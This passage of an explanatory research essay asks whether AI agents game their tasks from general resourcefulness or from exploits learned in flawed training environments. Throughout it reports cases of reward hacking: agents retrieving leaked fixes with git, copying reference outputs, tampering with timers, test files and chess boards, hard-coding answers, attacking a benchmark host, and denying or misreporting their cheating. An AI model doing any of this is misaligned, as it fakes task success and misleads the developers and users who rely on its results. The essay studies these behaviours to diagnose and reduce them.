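# General resourcefulness or learned exploits: how to tell why reasoning agents game their tasks

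## The two explanations and why the difference matters

AI companies train language models to act as agents by setting them tasks, scoring the results automatically and reinforcing whatever scored well. Some of the resulting agents score well in ways their designers did not intend. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training one model across many kinds of task, describes an agent that had to fix a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent's working folder included the project's Git history, a log of past code changes that contained the official fix. The agent ran `git show` to retrieve the fix, edited the function and checked the result, but anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that it could fix the bug unaided.

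Researchers have two main explanations for this behaviour. One, general resourcefulness, is that training makes agents persistent and inventive, so they find loopholes wherever they work. The other, learned exploits, is that some training tasks had loopholes, training rewarded the agent for using them, and the agent now repeats the same tricks or close variants. In the Django case, the developers saw similar behaviour in their training runs as well as in tests, which suggests a learned exploit. But training can only reward a trick that the agent has already tried, so rewarding the trick doesn't explain why the agent first tried it.

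### How reasoning training works

An agent is a language model with tools. It reads the task, then writes out its reasoning, runs commands and reads their output until it submits something. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards the model for the outcome of a task it has reasoned about at length. It takes place in training environments, each of which consists of a task, the tools for attempting it and a grader that scores the attempt. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. For coding tasks, it is usually a set of tests that the agent's code has to pass.

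Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one task and two of them pass. The grader gives a reward of 1 to each pass and 0 to each failure, so the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of one common method, the training algorithm subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, which leaves +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. It then adjusts the model's parameters in proportion, making everything the model wrote in the passing attempts a little more probable and everything it wrote in the failing ones a little less. The developers repeat this over very many tasks.

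The adjustment covers the whole attempt. The algorithm has no record of which step earned the reward, or of whether the task's designers would have approved. If one of the two passing attempts used `git show`, the agent becomes more likely to use that command the next time it is given a bug report and a Git history. It also becomes more likely to repeat the other things it did in that attempt, such as searching the folder for anything useful or starting on a fourth idea after three had failed. Those broader habits also earn rewards on tasks with no loophole, and the two explanations differ largely on whether rewarding them there is enough by itself to produce exploits.

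### Exploits and the environments that reward them

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly on the evaluation but that the model's developers or users did not intend. Many researchers call this reward hacking, and evaluators often just call it cheating. An exploit is one act of specification gaming, and an exploit type is a group of exploits that work by the same mechanism. The exploit rate is the share of attempts in which the agent uses an exploit. The honest path is the way of doing the task that its designers intended.

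An agent can use more than one type of exploit in a single attempt. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (Nishimura-Gasparian, 2025) describes a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code ran a reference program first and then timed o3's. o3 wrote code that returned a copy of the reference program's output, and labelled this a "cheating route" in a comment. Later in the same attempt, it tampered with the timer. Copying a leaked answer and altering the measurement are different types of exploit, and an agent that has learned one has not necessarily learned the other.

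*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds of flaw. Sometimes the scoring rule is wrong. In one boat-racing game, the agent got points for pickups along the course, so it drove in circles collecting them and ignored the finish line. Sometimes the rule is reasonable but the environment has a loophole, like the Git history in the Django task. Developers have to rewrite the reward in the first case and close the loophole in the second. In both cases the environment is flawed, meaning that it rewards at least one exploit, while a sound environment rewards none.

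*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a flawed and a patched version of one environment, which contains 103 coding problems whose test cases the researchers deliberately made incorrect. In the flawed version, an agent can still score by ending the program before any test runs, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The researchers blocked these exploits in the patched version and used it to train comparison models that had no chance to learn them.

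Investigators outside the laboratory don't get such a clean pair, and it is hard to certify that an environment is sound. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model write patches meant to pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, then ran each passing patch beside the official fix to see whether the two behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 SWE-bench tasks (22.4%) accepted such a patch. The figure rose to 57.8% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same tasks and tests. An environment that looks sound today may therefore be exploitable by a stronger model.

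Rajan also checked recorded attempts that the developers of an open coding agent had already used to train it, having kept them because the tests passed. Of 873 such attempts, 19.4% behaved differently from the official fix on a case described in the bug report. A review by another model, which no person checked, judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these contained a table of answers, which it used when it detected the tests' random seeds. Others may have been honest mistakes, but training on them still reinforces the mistakes. Even a few percent is a lot of material from which to learn exploits.

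### What agents do at present

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, surveyed the evidence up to September 2026 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. In mild cases, agents hard-code the answers that a test expects. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to use an exploit in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one set of tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. The reviewing model judged that the agent had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful runs. In an extreme case, in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Rogero notes that agents often escalate when developers close an easy route.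 For example, when the Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried other commands. Rogero also notes that successful cheating during training reinforces itself. The escalation seems to fit general resourcefulness, while the reinforcement seems to fit learned exploits, and the survey includes many examples of both. Studies disagree on whether more capable models exploit more often.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a test by the UK AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. But the rate of cheating differs enormously between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal,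 2026) quotes its December figures of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. So a high exploit rate is probably not an unavoidable result of training a capable agent. It is less clear why some agents have low rates. Their environments may be sound, they may have been trained separately against cheating, or they may have come to recognise this sort of test.

### The two explanations as Nishimura-Gasparian gave them

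In a 2025 post, Nishimura-Gasparian observed that nearly all the recent examples came from models trained with extensive reinforcement learning, and offered two ways this training could be responsible.

One explanation is that agents game tasks because they are generally resourceful. Training can make models more persistent, better at finding creative solutions, and more willing to try something that will probably fail when they have no better option. It may also lead them to think about how they will be evaluated. These traits help on a wide range of tasks, so training strengthens them even when every reward is deserved. When the resulting agent faces a task that is very hard to do honestly and easy to fake, the same traits lead it to fake the result.

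The learned-exploits explanation begins with imperfect rewards. Nishimura-Gasparian thought it likely that graders are wrong on some fraction of training tasks. Models would find exploits on those tasks, training would reinforce them, and the models would then *generalise*, carrying the behaviour over to new tasks after training. On this explanation, the agent may also think about its grader's weaknesses, but it does so because training has rewarded that kind of thinking.

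The post distinguishes the two explanations by whether reinforcement learning would teach this behaviour even if every reward signal were perfect. It would if the behaviour comes from general resourcefulness, but not if it comes from learned exploits, because the agent would have had nothing to learn from. Both processes could be at work in one agent. Nishimura-Gasparian added that many of the exploits were too difficult for models from before 2024, so some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a change in inclination.

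A single case rarely shows which explanation is right. When the research group Palisade asked models to win a chess game against a powerful engine, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes replaced the engine with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position. Neither developer had probably trained its model to tamper with chess files, which is evidence for resourcefulness. But a model that had earned rewards by editing test files until they passed would have learned something quite close to editing a board file until it shows a win. Choosing between the two explanations therefore requires knowing what the training included.

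Outsiders mostly do not know how much of the gaming each explanation accounts for. In May 2026 Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues published tests of many models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, and found that reasoning training raises exploit rates. They listed as a limitation that they could not tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had reinforced and how much from the styles of reasoning that such training imparts anyway. They had no access to the frontier models' training environments or to the recorded attempts.

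Access to a model and its training data is not always enough to find the cause either. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic searched its production models and training data for the origin of this biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. The habit appeared in training runs but did not become more frequent as training went on. Biased reasoning is a different fault from specification gaming, but this was the same kind of search, done with access that outsiders lack.

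### What hangs on the answer

If agents repeat exploits that flawed environments taught them, developers should be able to remove the exploits by finding those environments, repairing or discarding them, and training again. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large investment in this remedy. The company had found that environments where a model can cheat, or cannot succeed without cheating, are "disproportionately large contributors" to misaligned behaviour. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of specification gaming, and resumed from an earlier saved copy of the model. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from exploits to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair.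 Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed warnings as false alarms. Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training is the only cause of its models' misbehaviour.

The further a learned exploit spreads, the more thorough the repairs must be. If agents only repeat the particular tricks that earned rewards, a few remaining flaws will do limited damage. But if one rewarded trick makes an agent more willing to try all the others, developers have to be extremely careful that none of their environments can be exploited, as Nishimura-Gasparian pointed out. Rajan's results suggest that this would be hard.

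If resourcefulness transfers, agents will also find exploits outside their training environments, such as in a customer's code or a new benchmark. Developers could fix every training environment they own and still ship an agent that games a user's badly specified task. They could not simply train away persistence and inventiveness, because these traits are much of what makes an agent useful. They would have to put more effort into limiting what agents can access and monitoring them while they work.

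A small test from November 2026 suggests what exploits in unrepaired places could look like. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of tasks with deliberate temptations to cheat, and it cheated at a near-zero rate on almost all of them. On a task from a public benchmark with accidental flaws, the same model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and tuned its solution to the test data. peralice calls this result very tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. It fits equally well with an agent that still looks for loopholes and with one that has unlearned only the kind of exploit its developer trained against.

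Which explanation is right also matters for measuring capabilities. METR (2026) tried to estimate how many hours of human work a software task can take before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes it only half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when exploits counted as failures and more than 270 when they counted as successes, and METR considered neither number robust. If exploits are learned, the gap between the two estimates should narrow as developers repair their environments, but if they come from resourcefulness, it could well widen as agents improve.

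An investigator would first write down what each explanation predicts, then try to trace a single exploit back to the training that may have produced it. Next, they would compare models before and after reasoning training, and run experiments that train on some exploit types and test on others, or that repair the environments and measure how much exploitation remains. Finally, they would study the trained agent to see when it uses exploits, what it gives up to do so, and whether it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

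## Writing down what each explanation predicts

An investigator who already favours one explanation can make almost any exploit fit it, including o1-preview's tampering with the chess files. Writing down each explanation's predictions in advance makes this harder. It also exposes a problem with the explanations, because each one combines answers to two questions.

### What the agent learned and what taught it

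The two explanations differ on what the agent learned and what taught it. The agent could have learned a specific exploit or a general habit, and the environments that taught it could have been flawed or sound. Under general resourcefulness, the agent learned a general habit from sound environments. Under the simplest form of learned exploits, it learned a specific exploit from flawed environments. The other two combinations are also possible.

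| | Flawed environments taught it | Sound environments taught it |
|---|---|---|
| A specific exploit | Learned exploits: the agent edits test files because editing test files earned rewards | A routine that becomes an exploit elsewhere: reading the Git history helped the agent understand code, and on a new task the history contains the fix |
| A general habit | The mixed case: rewarded exploits taught the agent to look for loopholes, and it now finds new ones | General resourcefulness: persistence and inventiveness earned rewards on honest work, and they lead to loopholes when the honest path fails |

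Agents in training get many chances to learn specific exploits. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that before the developers added defences, agents read the Git history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%.

A sound environment can reward a routine that becomes an exploit elsewhere. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) looked for signs of exploits in eight models on twenty coding tasks. On one task, every model searched the installed software packages, and the paper concluded that this was better read as ordinary engineering. The same search would be an exploit if one of those packages contained the answer. A model can also learn a specific exploit before reinforcement learning begins, from examples it imitates. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that when even a tiny share of those examples showed exploits, some models later exploited a flawed reward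 that they would not otherwise have exploited.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers some evidence for the mixed case. Its experiments rewarded models for finding loopholes in real historical regulations, then tested them on synthetic and fictional rules. The best version found a larger share of the loopholes in the test rules than models trained on those rules did, by over 15 percentage points. Because the training rewarded finding loopholes directly, this result shows that the skill carries over, but it is weaker evidence that an agent given an ordinary task would look for loopholes.

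People are most likely to misunderstand each other when they discuss the mixed case. It counts as learned exploits by Nishimura-Gasparian's criterion, because training with perfect reward signals would not have produced it. In a test on unfamiliar tasks, however, it looks just like general resourcefulness. Repairing the environments and retraining should help, but until then a developer can't protect users by watching for a list of known exploits.

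The distinction between flawed and sound environments isn't perfectly clear either. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* found that training can reinforce reasoning that leans toward exploits even when no exploit is rewarded.

### Environments that never reward giving up

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a post from July 2026, discusses why agents still exploit so much even though AI companies know that flawed environments teach exploits and have been repairing those environments. One explanation it suggests is that many environments never reward an agent for admitting failure. This could explain how sound environments might also produce agents that exploit.

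Suppose a coding agent in training has tried every honest approach it can think of. It could report that it is stuck or try something illegitimate. If the environment has no simulated user to receive the report, reporting always scores zero, while anything else the agent tries has some chance of scoring. Over many tasks, the agent may learn the rule "never stop, no matter what". As it becomes more capable, it then tries to exploit smaller and smaller holes in a grader.

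Developers can add tasks that reward giving up, such as a request to fix a bug in a repository that doesn't exist. But the agent discovers almost immediately that this task is impossible. Unless some tasks turn out to be impossible only after very long work, the agent can learn to admit failure early in a task but never late in one. The post argues that this would happen even to an agent that at first carried honest reporting over from short tasks to long ones, because the long tasks would never reward honesty.

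Agents also need to tell users about more than failure. A good engineer may go back to a manager to ask for clarification, object to the plan or mention a small change. Many vendors build environments, and the author suspects that some simulate users carelessly and that vendors reward different responses to the same situation. If so, no single rule would fit every environment, and an agent that can't recognise whose environment it is in would do best to carry on with the task.

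*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out the arithmetic of a closely related choice, whether to answer or say "I don't know". Suppose "I don't know" always earns a reward of *b*, while an answer has probability *p* of being right and earns *r* if it is. Answering then earns *pr* on average, and to a first approximation training favours answering when *pr* is greater than *b*. If *r* is 1 and *p* is 5%, answering earns 0.05 on average, so setting *b* to 0.1 makes admitting ignorance the better choice. If *b* is zero, answering is better however small the chance of being right. But if developers set *b* too high, the model will give up on problems it could have solved.

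*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested the central claim on small models. The researchers trained four models on competition maths problems and told them to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. Every problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward. After training, the models hardly ever gave it, even when a problem lacked a key piece of information. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which the reply did earn a reward. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B declined 73% of the unanswerable problems in one test set, compared with 1% after ordinary training. It also declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, a kind it had not trained on, compared with 1% after ordinary training. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems before it improved much.

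This is good evidence that whether models learn to admit failure depends on what their training rewards. But these models weren't agents and had no exploits available. They made up answers, which doesn't by itself show that an agent in the same position would tamper with a grader.

The evidence from frontier agents is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes coding tasks with an obstacle that the agent could not remove, such as missing network access. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for honestly admitting that it could not finish them. On a test of deception in coding, GPT-5 then misrepresented its work 17% of the time, compared with 47% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new tasks may not explain the whole difference. Still, OpenAI was rewarding admissions by August 2025, which rules out the simplest version of the argument in its case.

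GPT-5 still exploited tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any pass is an exploit. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 passed 54% and o3 passed 49%. When the agents could stop by flagging the task for a human, the rates fell to 9% and 12%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Similarly, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that permission to skip an impossible task greatly reduced exploits by OpenAI's and xAI's models but not by the others they tested. So some agents will stop when given an explicit way to do so, but will otherwise continue. That is roughly what the post would predict for an agent that has learned when to stop from particular environments, though an agent that simply follows instructions well would behave the same way.

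Ten months after the GPT-5 card, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes OpenAI attributing this partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". That sounds like an agent that has learned never to stop, but it doesn't explain how the agent learned this.

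*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* acknowledges having "no direct evidence" about how environments simulate users. It estimates that four to ten people with an unbiased sample of a company's environments could probably find the cause of the misbehaviour in a month or two. This may be optimistic, since Anthropic searched for the origin of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find it. If the post's argument is nonetheless right, developers could go beyond repairing graders by rewarding agents for reporting failure on long tasks as well as short ones, while keeping persistence where it is useful.

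### Ability as a rival explanation

Alongside the two main explanations, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* raised the possibility that agents exploit tasks simply because they have become able to. Some agents on ImpossibleBench passed a test by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. A model that can't write such an object can't use this exploit, whatever its training rewarded. If ability alone explained exploitation, exploit rates would rise with general ability under any kind of training, and each type of exploit would appear once agents became capable of it.

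Comparisons between models don't support this. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally exploited more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 exploited less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and found no systematic relationship between capability and exploitation. *SpecBench* (2026) found the reverse, with stronger models showing a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. That gap is an imperfect measure of exploitation, since a weak model can fail hidden tests through poor engineering.

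*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives the clearest comparison. Thaman tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that they could do honestly but that also offered shortcuts. o3 succeeded on 87.9% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 86.2%, so they were about equally able, but o3 used exploits in 11.8% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none.

Rankings of ability can also be circular, since a model may look capable partly because it exploits its tasks. *Every Model Cheats* reports that exploits inflated some benchmark scores to as much as five times what the models achieved without them.

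An agent still has to be able to carry out an exploit before it can use one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models without reasoning training sometimes made too little progress on a data-entry task to be able to exploit it. An investigator can check for this by directly asking the agent to use the exploit in a harmless setting. If it can't, the fact that it didn't use the exploit on the original task is no evidence about its inclinations.

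### A simple model of when agents exploit

A small formula makes the predictions definite. Let *S* measure how closely the exploit available on a task resembles exploits that training rewarded, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (nearly identical). Let *D* measure how difficult the honest path is, also from 0 to 1. Then:

log-odds of an exploit = *a* + *bS* + *cD*

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of −4 to about 2%. The constant *a* gives the exploit rate on an easy, unfamiliar task, while *b* and *c* give the effects of similarity and difficulty.

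In this example with invented numbers, *a* is −4 under both explanations. If the agent has only learned specific exploits, similarity matters and difficulty doesn't, so *b* is 4 and *c* is 0. If it is generally resourceful, *b* is 0 and *c* is 4.

| Task | *S* | *D* | Exploit rate under learned exploits | Exploit rate under general resourcefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
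| Easy, resembles training | 1 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Hard, resembles training | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Hard, unfamiliar | 0 | 1 | 2% | 50% |

On a hard task that resembles training, both explanations predict an exploit half the time, so observing one doesn't help the investigator choose between them. Much of the public evidence has this problem because it consists of coding agents tampering with tests on hard coding tasks. An exploit on a hard, unfamiliar task is far more informative.

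Researchers have estimated terms like these from real data. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) fitted a model of this general form to agents' behaviour on impossible coding tasks. Pressure in the prompt multiplied the odds of an exploit by 1.76, which adds about 0.57 to the log-odds. The estimate was imprecise, and the data were only just inconsistent with no effect. Thaman tested the effect of difficulty by making harder versions of each task with the same available exploits. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions, up from 12. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, and o3's rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, an increase of 0.6 in the log-odds.

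Flawed environments may teach exploits mainly on hard tasks, so we can't infer from this that o3 is generally resourceful. In the analysis by Bottman and Oblomkov, each update pushes a model towards the option with the higher average reward, in proportion to the difference between the two averages. Suppose an exploit always gets a reward of 1, and an honest attempt gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. When honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, the difference is 0.05. When they succeed 10% of the time, it is 0.9, so other things being equal the push towards the exploit is 18 times as strong.

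Such training could teach an agent an exploit that it uses only when the honest path is hard. In the formula, the similarity term would become 4*SD*. The agent would then exploit half of the hard tasks that resemble training and 2% of everything else. Easy, familiar tasks would no longer separate the explanations, but hard, unfamiliar ones still would.

The formula also can't distinguish the mixed case from general resourcefulness, because a general habit gives the same numbers whether flawed or sound environments taught it. And no single value of *a* will fit every task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found exploit rates of 82.5% on one family of tasks and 16.3% on another. The highest rate of any model it tested was 76.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Thaman recorded no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tasks. Exploit rates from different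 benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly, so an investigator should run different agents on the same tasks.

### How much one exploit should count

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. For an exploit on the hard, unfamiliar task, the ratio is 50% divided by 1.8%, or about 28 in favour of general resourcefulness. The investigator multiplies their starting odds by this ratio to get their new odds. Someone who thought learned exploits four times as likely as general resourcefulness would now think general resourcefulness about seven times as likely as learned exploits.

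An honest attempt at the same task is much weaker evidence. Its probability is 98% under learned exploits and 50% under general resourcefulness, a ratio of about 2. About five honest attempts would be needed to offset the evidence from one exploit.

Multiplying by 28 again for each further exploit is valid only if the observations are independent under each explanation. This would give a ratio above 20,000 after three exploits. But exploits of the same kind aren't independent, because they all depend on the investigator being right that the task is unfamiliar.

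Suppose there is a 10% chance that, unknown to the investigator, training rewarded something very similar, so that *S* was really 1. The learned-exploits explanation then predicts an exploit with probability 10% of 50% plus 90% of 1.8%, or 6.6%, and the likelihood ratio drops from 28 to about 7.6. If the agent uses the same exploit three times, the ratio rises only to about 10, and further repetitions can't push it past 10, because one hidden flaw in training would explain them all. Three exploits of unrelated kinds, each with its own 10% chance of a hidden precedent, would give a ratio of about 430. An investigator should therefore look for different kinds of exploits before looking for more instances of the same one.

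Repeated exploits within one run are even weaker evidence. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and a way to read the hidden solution. Agents often needed several games to discover the exploit. Once an agent had used it, it almost always used it again, so seven exploits in such a run are closer to one independent observation than to seven.

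### The predictions

Novelty and spread across domains directly test whether the agent learned something specific or general. The mix of exploit types an agent uses is suggestive but easier to misread. When Zhong and colleagues sorted exploits on a set of impossible tasks into four types, OpenAI's models used each type in more than 14% of cases, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of cases. A broad mix may reflect a general habit, or training environments with many different flaws.

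Timing covers when a behaviour appears during training and when the agent turns to it within an attempt. Sensitivity to effort means how readily the agent gives up an exploit when the honest path becomes easier or the exploit becomes more laborious. The repair test compares agents trained from the same starting point on either the original or the repaired environments. It is the best test of which environments taught the behaviour, because a general habit looks much the same whichever environments it came from. Reward-seeking, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, could also look like a general habit in most of these observations, so it needs its own test.

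| Observation | Specific exploits from flawed environments | General habit from flawed environments | General habit from sound environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Few exploits of types unlike those that training rewarded | Many exploits of new types | Many exploits of new types |
| Spread across domains | Mostly the domains that had flawed environments | Beyond those domains, perhaps more weakly | Any domain where honest work is hard |
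| Exploit-type profile | Narrow, matching the flaws in training | Broad, with a surplus of the rewarded types | Broad, depending on what each task leaves open |
| Timing | Rises after an exploit first earns rewards; often the agent's first move in an attempt | Rises after exploits earn rewards, then extends to other types | Rises gradually as persistence grows; usually follows failed honest tries |
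| Sensitivity to cost | Low, unless the agent learned the exploit only for hard tasks | Could be low or high | High: exploits become rare when the honest path is easy |
| Repairing environments and retraining | Exploits largely disappear | Exploits largely disappear, including types the repairs never addressed | Little change |

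## Tracing a single exploit back to training

An exploit is strong evidence of general resourcefulness only if training never rewarded anything like it, which means that *S* in the formula above is close to 0. To estimate *S* for a real incident, an investigator describes what the agent did and then looks for precedents in its training record. Whether they find one depends heavily on how they describe the exploit.

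### Three descriptions of the same exploit

An investigator can describe an exploit by its exact action, its mechanism or its aim. The exact action is what the agent did, down to the command and the file. The mechanism is the kind of flaw the agent used and how, so exploits with the same mechanism belong to the same exploit type. The aim is what the agent stood to gain. Here are the three descriptions of two earlier cases, the Django bug and the chess game against a powerful engine.

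| | Django bug | Chess game |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Ran `git show` to retrieve the official fix | Overwrote the file that stores the positions of the pieces |
| Mechanism | Copied an answer left within reach | Changed the record that decides the result |
| Aim | Pass the tests without working out the fix | Win without outplaying the engine |

Suppose the chess agent's training included no chess but did reward it for editing test files until the tests passed. Its chess exploit would then be a new action that uses a familiar mechanism. Someone who favours general resourcefulness could accurately call the exploit novel, while someone who favours learned exploits could just as accurately call it a repeat.

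Searching training for the exact action in an exploit is usually too narrow to be useful, because file names and commands differ between almost any two settings. Searching for the same aim is too broad, because every training environment rewards a high score. Most of the useful evidence is therefore about the mechanism. But a mechanism can also be described too broadly or too narrowly. For example, "changed the record that decides the result" covers test files, timers and exam transcripts. An investigator should write down the mechanism before searching, because it is easy to adjust the description afterwards to create a match or rule one out.

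An investigator who finds a match in the training record also needs to know whether the exploit earned more reward on average than honest attempts at the same task, since that difference pushes training towards the exploit. If the honest attempts all passed too, the exploit would have earned full reward, but training would not have favoured it over them.

The last step is to check whether the agent could have got the idea from *pretraining*, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. That text includes programmers explaining how to skip a failing test, researchers listing the exploits of earlier agents, and the Star Trek story in which Captain Kirk beats an unwinnable test by reprogramming the simulator. An agent may therefore know an exploit that no training environment rewarded. Such an exploit wasn't learned through reinforcement learning,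 but it is also less inventive than it looks.

An exploit can come from both the text a model has read and the rewards it received. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model knowledge of exploits, through specially written documents or through its prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic, where it learned to use exploits. Someone who searched only the reinforcement learning record of such a model would find the rewards but not the source of the idea. A partial check is to ask a checkpoint from before reasoning training to list ways of cheating at the task. If it lists the exploit, the agent didn't need reinforcement learning to think of it.

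### What developers have found in their own records

The closest match between a model's exploit and its behaviour in training comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reported in the February 2025 system card that the model sometimes special-cased tests, either by writing code that returned the expected values or by changing the tests to fit its code's output. It often labelled the special case in a comment. Automated classifiers had found the same pattern in training transcripts, and Anthropic attributed it to specification gaming during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed the behaviour because it was rare in normal use.

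The behaviour matches the exact action rewarded in training, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically special-cased only after trying several general solutions, running the tests, debugging and failing repeatedly. The table of predictions lists this timing as a sign of general resourcefulness. Here the developer traced the exploit to rewards in training, so timing alone is weak evidence. Perhaps training rewarded special-casing mainly on tasks where honest attempts kept failing, as in the version of the formula where similarity matters only when the task is hard.

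GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "calculator hacking", and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". It would make sense if training rewarded the use of web tools without checking what the model used them for. The model would then have learned to make tool calls that earned the reward without doing the expected search.

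Williams and colleagues also took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated audit of these replies would have revealed calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. A developer could run the same conversations through a series of checkpoints to see when a habit like this began, then look at what the model was training on at the time.

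This method can miss a habit that depends on a tool. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations gave an estimate of 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the real one. An investigator relying on the replay could easily have concluded that the habit had almost disappeared.

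### A rewarded quirk that spread

The most complete public trace of an exploit back to training is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, a mostly harmless habit. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, the investigators had noticed that the word was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

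OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing rewards within a task gives much better evidence than finding goblins in the training record. It still leaves some doubt about what raised the score, since a playful answer may mention a goblin but score well for other reasons. A developer could check by deleting the goblin and scoring the answer again.

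The rewards applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a model's own outputs become training data and strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

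The spread of a behaviour across topics doesn't by itself show that it comes from a general trait. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's goblin habit to one reward, yet the habit appeared across many topics, in a model whose users could not select the personality that first earned that reward. The habit had nothing to do with persistence or inventiveness, but an exploit that spread the same way would have looked like general resourcefulness to an investigator who saw only GPT-5.5.

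The comparison is limited because a model can mention a goblin in any answer, whereas an exploit needs a suitable flaw, and the agent has to notice it and often has to adapt its method. An exploit that spreads to very different environments is therefore more impressive than a word that does. The goblins mainly show that we can't infer a general habit just from the number of places where a behaviour turns up.

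### Chess and the limits of an outside view

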